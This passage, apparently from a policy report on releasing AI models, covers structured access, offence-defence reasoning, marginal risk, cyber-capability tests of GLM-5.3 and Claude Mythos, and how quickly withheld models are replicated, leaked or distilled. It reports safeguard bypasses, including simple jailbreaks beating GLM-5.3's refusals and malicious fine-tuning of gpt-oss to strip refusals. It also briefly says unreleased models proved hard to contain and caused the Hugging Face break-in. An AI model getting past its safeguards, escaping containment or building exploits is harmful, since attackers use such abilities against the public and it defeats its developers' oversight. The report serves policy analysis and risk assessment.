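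| Fully open | Download every part of the system | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The further down the table a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the harder it is for the developer to control the risks. At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer can also limit access to selected people, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works better for a hosted model because the developer can withdraw access, whereas a person approved to download the weights can send them to a colleague.

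The gradient is useful mainly because it shows how many decisions the word "release" covers. It works less well as a single scale, because each step of a staged release can be at a different level. An API that serves fifty chosen companies is also at the same level as one that serves everybody, although they carry very different risks. Solaiman says that the framework does not capture every detail.

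Solaiman found that developers increasingly closed or limited access to their language models after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally open or nearly so, while large companies tended to close their more powerful models. The pattern is weaker now that companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights of very capable models.

### Access for outside researchers

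Researchers who study how a model works internally need more than a hosted service or a basic API provides. OpenAI gradually offered more access through the GPT-3 API. Besides the probabilities of the most likely next words, users could get embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model just before it makes a prediction. From December 2021, users could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own data while the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. Academics could apply for lower prices.

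Shevlane proposes two ways to go further. A researcher could write an analysis program and send it to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. Or the developer could give deeper access to approved researchers who agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. The first arrangement reveals less, but it suits planned tests better than exploration, where a researcher uses each result to decide what to examine next. The researcher would also have to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model. The second would let researchers explore freely, but the developer would again have to rely on them not to pass information on.

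Nobody knows exactly how much of a model researchers can see before it becomes too easy to copy. Shevlane asks whether they could study individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, or only the general activity of its layers. Even a limited API can reveal more than its owner intends. Solaiman reports that EleutherAI's testing software helped outsiders work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models in OpenAI's API, which OpenAI had not stated.

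Running a secure service for their own models is expensive for universities and small laboratories. Shevlane suggests a central platform, a "GitHub for structured access", that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use what. Governments could also require companies to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Without such a rule, a company chooses who may examine its model and can refuse its critics.

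### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

In April 2026, Anthropic used structured access for its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The software flaws it had found could be repaired, but the model could also help criminals find and exploit others. Anthropic therefore withheld it from the public and gave access to a group of large companies and organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in free use.

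In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. By June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and repairing them had become slower than finding them. Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to the model, bringing the total to roughly 200. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, so the restriction kept the model from most defenders as well as from attackers.

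A week later Anthropic offered one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but at first it affected most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Approved organisations got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also began keeping records of all traffic on both models for 30 days so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

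That summer, three days after the launch, the American government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take both models offline. It ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, apparently because the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. A developer can treat users differently only if it can tell them apart. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it suspended both models for everyone.

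OpenAI adopted similar methods. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. Later in June, at the government's request, it offered GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In September it announced that its Astra model would soon be widely available, but that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

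By October Anthropic had turned its list of partners into an application process with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier with a passport or other official photo identification, and use Mythos models to analyse malicious software or respond to an attack. Companies that test other organisations' defences can apply for the middle tier, for up to 75 people. The highest tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, has a default limit of 25 people, and requires a review with the American government. Members of the program must let Anthropic retain data, with a few exceptions, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a violation.

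The tiers partly address the complaint that safeguards obstruct defenders, as they did when Hugging Face's staff investigated the break-in of July 2026. But Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days, which is too slow during an attack, so defenders would need to apply in advance. The programme also relaxes the safeguards without revealing the model's inner workings, so it does little for researchers who want to study them.

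### Models that stay inside the company

Developers withhold some models even from selected customers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release. A developer may therefore leave a model unreleased without considering it too dangerous to release.

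By November, the danger of releasing models had itself become a reason to withhold them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Some people favoured doing so and selling products based on the models for business, science and mathematics.

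If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders could still benefit without using it directly, as biologists did from AlphaFold 2. This has already happened in mathematics, where an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check a proof without the model that helped produce it. But nobody outside the company can check whether the model is safe unless the company gives them access. Internal use also leaves the company's staff with abilities that nobody else has.

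Shevlane designed structured access to control what users do with a model, so it offers less protection when the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. According to Mills, the companies have found their newest models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models.

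## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

A published model can be used both by people who want to do harm and by people who want to stop them. In 2019 the developers of Grover and CTRL argued that releasing their models would help the defenders more. OpenAI feared that releasing GPT-2 would help attackers more, although it later found no strong evidence of misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which each side would be right.

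In international relations, the "offence-defence balance" is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the idea to knowledge, asking whether publishing a piece of research would help attackers or defenders more. They consider only security, so a publication that helps attackers more could still be worthwhile if it speeds up science or makes people richer.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

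The effect of a publication depends partly on counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would have obtained the knowledge without it. An attacker may make the same discovery independently or hear of it from another attacker. Defenders may also make the discovery themselves. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and spends heavily on fighting misuse of its platform, so it may well find a relevant insight before any attacker does.

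Attackers might also learn the same thing from another laboratory's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard that possibility, as well as the argument that a paper adds little to what others have published. If every laboratory relied on these arguments, none would withhold anything. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what the whole field should decide. This is a good rule for a conference, or for laboratories that have made an agreement, but a laboratory acting alone still has to consider whether withholding its work will protect anybody.

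A publication helps only people who come across it, understand it and can supply whatever it leaves out, such as computing power or practical skill. Knowledge meant for one side can also help the other. For example, an attacker who knows how a detector works can learn to avoid it.

Defenders benefit from publication only if a defence is available. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are fundamental to the system. Publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium would help a country build a bomb, but it would not help anyone shelter from one.

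If a defence exists, somebody has to get it to everyone at risk. A website's owner can change the code once and protect every visitor, but other repairs are much more expensive to spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system with one that had no master key. The researcher came from computer security, where people often publish flaws, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

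### The Goldilocks zone

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication makes the most difference to attackers of moderate ability, because the least capable cannot apply the knowledge and the most capable would have discovered it anyway. They call this middle range the Goldilocks zone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a result, 300 of them could apply it, and 250 of those 300 would have found it without the publication. Publication then adds 50 attackers. In general, if N people want to misuse a result, a share *a* of them could apply it, and a share *c* of those would have found it anyway, then publication adds N × *a* × (1 − *c*) attackers.

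The size of the zone depends on how hard the discovery was to make and on what the researchers publish. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have made it, almost no attacker would have found it on their own, and publication adds nearly all 300. If the researchers publish a program that anyone can run, many more people can apply the result. If 800 people can use it and the same 250 would have found it anyway, publication adds 550.

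Ideas, code and model weights help different people. An original idea matters most to highly skilled attackers, who can do the rest of the work themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers, because skilled ones could write their own from the paper. Weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

The calculation counts all attackers as equally dangerous, but some are more dangerous than others. The 250 who would have found the result anyway might include an intelligence agency that could do more damage than the 50 newcomers combined. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since a government's ability to build its own model doesn't justify releasing one to everyone else.

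### A software flaw and a cloned voice

The framework gives very different answers for a flaw in a web browser and for a program that imitates a person's voice.

| | Flaw in a web browser | Program that imitates a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite likely, because software has a constant supply of flaws and they are easier to find than scientific discoveries | A few might build one, but most criminals could not |
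| Can they apply it? | Easily, if someone publishes a working attack | Easily with a finished tool, much less easily with only a paper |
| Is there a defence? | Yes, developers can often write a complete repair within weeks | Only a partial one, since people recognise each other by voice |
| What does spreading the defence cost? | Little, because many programs update themselves | A lot, because people and companies have to change their habits |

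Publishing the browser flaw is usually good for security if the developer has had time to prepare a fix. Publishing the voice program is more likely to help attackers. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is too useful to give up. A company can require its staff to call back on a known number before sending money, but every other company and every family would have to adopt the same rule.

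Software that detects artificial voices would not solve the problem either. Someone would have to monitor calls and pay for the computing, and the software would sometimes flag real conversations. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. The Grover team filtered out the fake articles its detector recognised and found that the rest were harder to catch, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

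Shevlane and Dafoe expect this difficulty to be common in AI. AI does things that normally require a person, such as talking or writing, so misuse often affects how people deal with one another, which a software update can't fix. Some researchers proposed warning the public that text might be fake, but people who take the warning seriously may also stop believing true reports. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

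### What defenders of openness reply

Supporters of release have continued to compare AI research with computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped to copy GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI waited several months. His comparison does not show that OpenAI waited too long, because a month is often enough to repair software but, as EFF had objected in 2019, nobody could repair the public's credulity.

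The comparison has become more apt since 2020, because AI models can now find and exploit software flaws themselves. Defenders can use the same models to find these flaws first and repair them. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders.

The argument that publication helps defenders too is strong for software but weak for most other dangers. It also depends on defenders using the model as quickly as attackers do. A company that has to test a patch before installing it is at a disadvantage against a criminal who needs only one attack to work.

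### Marginal risk

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people should judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. If a model gives someone instructions that are also on the first page of a web search, the release adds very little risk.

Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps. The assessor describes the threat, estimates how serious it would be without open models, and lists the defences that already exist. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily people could defend against the increase, and states any assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including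 cyberattacks and biological weapons. They had better evidence about fake sexual images of real people, a harm that was already happening.

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took up the same idea in a July 2024 report. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. The NTIA was judging the open models of 2024, which were far less capable than today's, so its conclusion does not cover current releases.

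Kapoor's test conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice. A laboratory that measures marginal risk takes into account what other laboratories have already released, while Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten laboratories release models in turn, and each model raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points over the one before. Each release adds only a small risk, but together they add 20 points. A marginal-risk test is therefore a poor guide to whether the whole series of releases should continue, even though it is good at showing what one release will change.

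### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI measured both the marginal and the absolute risk of its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights in August 2025. Other developers had usually reported how often an open model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, thought this was a poor measure of risk because an attacker can retrain a downloaded model. They tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning.

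They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could improve a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

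Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared a retrained version of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High". The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model with web browsing.

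The additional training hardly improved the model's hacking. The model scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a program's code in private, but doing so on a live network would probably attract attention.

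OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in either field, and the company released it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method beforehand but did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights (METR, 2025).

Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated what an attacker could get out of it, since their training data covered only some of the relevant skills and their tools were simple. They also warned that a series of open releases, each adding only a little risk, could reach a dangerous level, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

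### Biological misuse

Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the risk from publication is clearest in biology. Some diseases have no vaccine after decades of work, so publishing a way to make a dangerous virus could help attackers long before it helped anyone else. How much current models would help an attacker is far less certain.

The gpt-oss study contains some of the most detailed evidence, and its results differ from test to test. One set of questions covered the stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored higher on these questions than an approximate baseline for human experts. Three other open models did about equally well, so the marginal risk on that test was small.

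Another test used laboratory procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that were not available online. The experts introduced a mistake into each procedure and asked the models what would go wrong. Even before the retraining, gpt-oss did significantly better than its rivals. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors, which matters because making a pathogen requires a lot of practical troubleshooting.

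More capable models have since appeared. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as "High" in biology. A year later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. This is evidence that GLM-5.2 answers such questions more readily, but not that its answers would enable anyone to make a weapon.

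These are all capability tests. Most substitute harmless questions for dangerous ones, and none involved handling a pathogen. Dario Amodei's warning that a model may soon help someone start a pandemic is a forecast, which the test scores make more plausible but don't confirm. Waiting for measured harm would be a bad way to settle the question, because the first case could kill a great many people.

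### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, an open model, has come close in cybersecurity to Claude Mythos Preview, which its developer considered too dangerous to release. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared the two models for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, partly because simple methods got past its refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They added that defenders could benefit from the model too.

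*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the main results of tests in which Anthropic gave models known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and counted how often they built a complete exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks involving other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

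In a separate session, a researcher let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

On 17 September, CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. On the V8 test, CAISI scored GLM-5.3 at 61.1% and the top American model at 100%. CAISI's figures differ from Anthropic's partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Irregular, a security research firm, then tried the model on 13 multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model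 carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though the leading closed models did better.

The release helped criminals more than the four-month gap suggests. CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, a form ordinary customers cannot get. For a criminal without access to Mythos, the alternative to GLM-5.3 would be the next-best downloadable model, and GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero on Anthropic's 100 tasks.

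Z.ai had tried to give defenders a head start by first sharing the model with a few partners and saying it would expand access gradually. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. But a two-week head start is short compared with the months Anthropic's partners had already had with Mythos Preview.

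Anthropic's figures come from capability tests in isolated environments, against targets created only for the tests. Vonk points out that Anthropic also competes with Z.ai. CAISI's and Irregular's results are still good reason to believe the model's abilities are real, though they don't measure how many criminals will use it.

In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals. In early October Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level and that there was little public evidence of much change. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, likewise reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. These reports count against the prediction of an immediate disaster, but they are weaker evidence that criminals were not using the model, because criminals rarely announce which tools they have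 used and investigators may not be able to tell.

### Patches that attackers can read

Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if the fix reaches users before an attack does. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send it to users, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (2026), Ament and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this.

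KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes how researchers tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, describes security fixes as ordinary improvements until it ships them, so that they attract less attention. The researchers gave the model a version of the browser, a few simple tools and everything public up to that version's release date. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and left it to work alone on building a web page that would steal a file from anyone who opened it.

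The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A post on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that each attack took between 12 and 48 hours. Each attack also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed, even though the researchers spent about $100,000.

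The test weakens one of the main reasons for treating software as easy to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that developers could fix a flaw within weeks and distribute the fix easily, which is still true. But if an attacker needs only a day or two to exploit the flaw, publishing the fix helps attackers until users have installed it. Mozilla could reduce this danger by releasing security fixes to users sooner after they appear in its code.

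The Firefox test measured capability, and an actual criminal would also have had to lure people to the page. A test with real websites came in October, when flaws became public in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had found two critical flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models, and PHP's developers released emergency repairs on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

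By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, as SC Media UK wrote in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This supports the claim that disclosure favours defenders when a repair is quick. Defenders found the flaws, and most sites seem to have avoided break-ins for the first five days. However, the attacks on the decoys show that working exploits existed, so any site that had not installed the repair was exposed. The interruptions to large websites also did harm, even without a break-in.

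The case supports publishing flaws with their fixes more strongly than it supports publishing models. The auditors used models from two companies that keep their strongest systems closed, so defenders may not have needed open weights. There is also no sign that withholding GLM-5.3 would have prevented the attacks on the decoys.

Lambert returned to his argument on 30 October, after a run of such disclosures that people were calling "Black October". He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous. He had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, but now thought "fine" was the wrong word for the expensive period of repairs ahead. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert did not count this as good evidence of new harm from AI, because criminals had been robbing such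 exchanges long before they had these models.

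## How long withholding a model delays others

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept the weights private. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at hacking. The time a developer gains by withholding a model depends on how others try to get the same abilities.

| Route | What the newcomer needs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A description of the method, training data, chips and experienced engineers | Meta roughly matched GPT-3 after 23 months |
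| Leak or theft | The file of weights | LLaMA's weights spread within about a week |
| Distillation | The model's answers, and another model to train on them | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of it |
| Falling costs | The same as for replication, but less money | The price of training a model like GPT-2 fell from about $50,000 to under $1,000 in five years |

Keeping the weights private and secure blocks only leaks and theft. A developer also has to keep its methods secret to slow replication, and restrict who can use the model to prevent distillation.

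### GPT-3 and its imitators

The most detailed study of replication is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier. He spent about 500 hours, mostly in 2022, tracing how models like GPT-3 spread after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. He compared nine models, including GPT-3, on their estimated cost, their estimated team size and what their developers published. He also interviewed or emailed about 30 experts.

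The delay varied by developer. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but did not release the weights or publish a paper about it until December 2021. The first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months and was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests. Meta shared the weights with researchers who applied, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could have obtained them.

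BLOOM, which anyone could download, followed in July 2022. It was similar to GPT-3 in size and design, though not a copy. In November 2022, 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could simply download a model that was clearly better than GPT-3. By contrast, two students had released a working copy of GPT-2 after six months.

Connor Leahy and others started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat service, to build an open version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They released a model with 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, one with 6 billion that June, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, in February 2022. Google and then CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, supplied the chips, but the volunteers never had enough to train a model of GPT-3's size.

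According to Cottier, the main obstacle for imitators in general was computing, followed by finding people who knew how to train such large models. He estimates that a typical project spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, though the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 81. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because data was comparatively cheap and OpenAI and others had published most of the ideas.

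His estimates also suggest how much time a developer gains by withholding each artefact. The lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX by about two months, but delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by only about two weeks. The lack of a large enough public dataset delayed EleutherAI by about four weeks. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters (the settings developers choose before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts its weights), and EleutherAI saved about a month by reusing them. These periods are short compared with two years, so withholding code alone would have delayed other developers only a little.

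OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, but publicity about what the model could do helped imitators more than anything else Cottier identified, ahead of donated computing and free software for training. OpenAI's strongest rivals, Google and DeepMind, already had the engineers, data and chips, but they had not realised how useful such a model would be or how reliably a larger one would improve. Cottier estimates that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another group would have taken about six months longer to make either discovery (plausible range 1 to 18 months).

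Cottier estimates that the GPT-3 paper came out about four months later than it could have, and the Gopher paper about nine months later. He thinks both delays slowed imitators significantly, but he did not calculate by how much. Many of his figures could be wrong by a factor of several, and they come from a handful of projects to build one kind of model. His ranking of the obstacles is more reliable than the number of weeks he assigns to each.

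### The leak of LLaMA

Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study, which he finished in December 2022, because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied, much as it had done with OPT-175B. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already saved.

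According to Meta, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests, although it was less than a tenth of the size. After the leak, people who could never have paid to train GPT-3 could run a model at least as good on a single powerful graphics card. They no longer needed to replicate GPT-3, although the leak had not made doing so any cheaper.

Sharing a model's weights only with selected recipients protects them much less than keeping them in-house. A developer that keeps them in-house has fewer people to trust, but an employee or a hacker could still take them. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with LLaMA, although Meta had not intended to release it to everyone. Meta published its successor, Llama 2, for general download in July 2023.

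### Waiting for the price to fall

Suppose training a model costs C today and the price halves every h years. A group with a smaller budget, B, can afford it after h × log2(C/B) years, where log2(C/B) is the number of times the price must halve to reach B.

The Brown University students who copied GPT-2 in 2019 thought a single training run of their copy cost $50,000. If the price halves every year, it falls to $25,000 after one year, $12,500 after two, and about $1,560 after five. A person with $1,000 can afford the run after log2(50) years, or about 5.6, which would be the spring of 2025.

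The actual price fell faster. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a model of GPT-2's size in 24 hours on eight Nvidia chips for $672. In January 2026 he reported matching GPT-2's test scores in three hours for about $73. Starting from $50,000 in August 2019, the price halved about every nine and a half months if measured to the first result, and about every eight months if measured to the second. Karpathy used better data and newer methods than OpenAI had in 2019. He therefore matched GPT-2's performance without repeating its original training, but that difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model that performs as well.

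The cost of training a model like GPT-3 fell at a similar rate. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million in 2020 and that Meta's equivalent cost $1.7 million two years later, so the cost halved about every eight and a half months. Much of the saving came from a new generation of chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. If the cost kept falling at that rate, someone with $10,000 would have to wait a little over seven years from 2020 to train an equivalent model.

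Nobody had to wait that long, because LLaMA leaked in the third year. The formula gives the time until a group can afford to train a model itself, but most people only need somebody richer to train one and publish it. If a company with enough money wants to publish, its budget B already exceeds the cost C, and the formula gives a delay of zero. The actual delay then depends on how soon the company learns that the model is worth building and how long the work takes.

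The formula also leaves out skill and failed attempts. Cottier puts the computing for GPT-3 at $49 million including experiments and mistakes, about four times the cost of the final run. Money can partly replace skill. He thought only the best three to seven laboratories could have copied GPT-3 on $2 million in 2022, while a group with $10 million could have done it with about four people who had two years' experience between them. Prices may also not keep halving at a steady rate, since a chip shortage could push them up.

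### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

A company that trains its model on a rival's answers still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but it can skip some of the work of figuring out how to get good answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, on their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about using it on somebody else's model against the owner's terms.

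Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Limiting each customer's use of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, does little to stop a company that can open thousands of accounts.

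The argument intensified in July, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that American officials had been taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

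Moonshot denied the accusation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said that K3's improvement came mainly from original work on the model's architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy (Lü, 2026, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*). His colleague Randy Xia joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The Chinese government also rejected the accusation and said that the country's AI companies had made their own progress (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*).

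Xia's dates are misleading. Fable 5 launched 37 days before K3, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But Anthropic had to take Fable offline for nearly three of those weeks, and Xia may have been counting from its return. Moonshot would have had a little over two weeks of access in total, which is too short to build a leading model from nothing. But a company could add a rival's answers late in the training of a model already months in development. Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

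Outside researchers complained that the White House had offered no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. They describe companies buying access through proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and switching to another supplier when one blocks them. Some tried to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning as well as their answers. OpenAI also accused Moonshot at the end of the month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

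Blocking accounts would not end distillation. A company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

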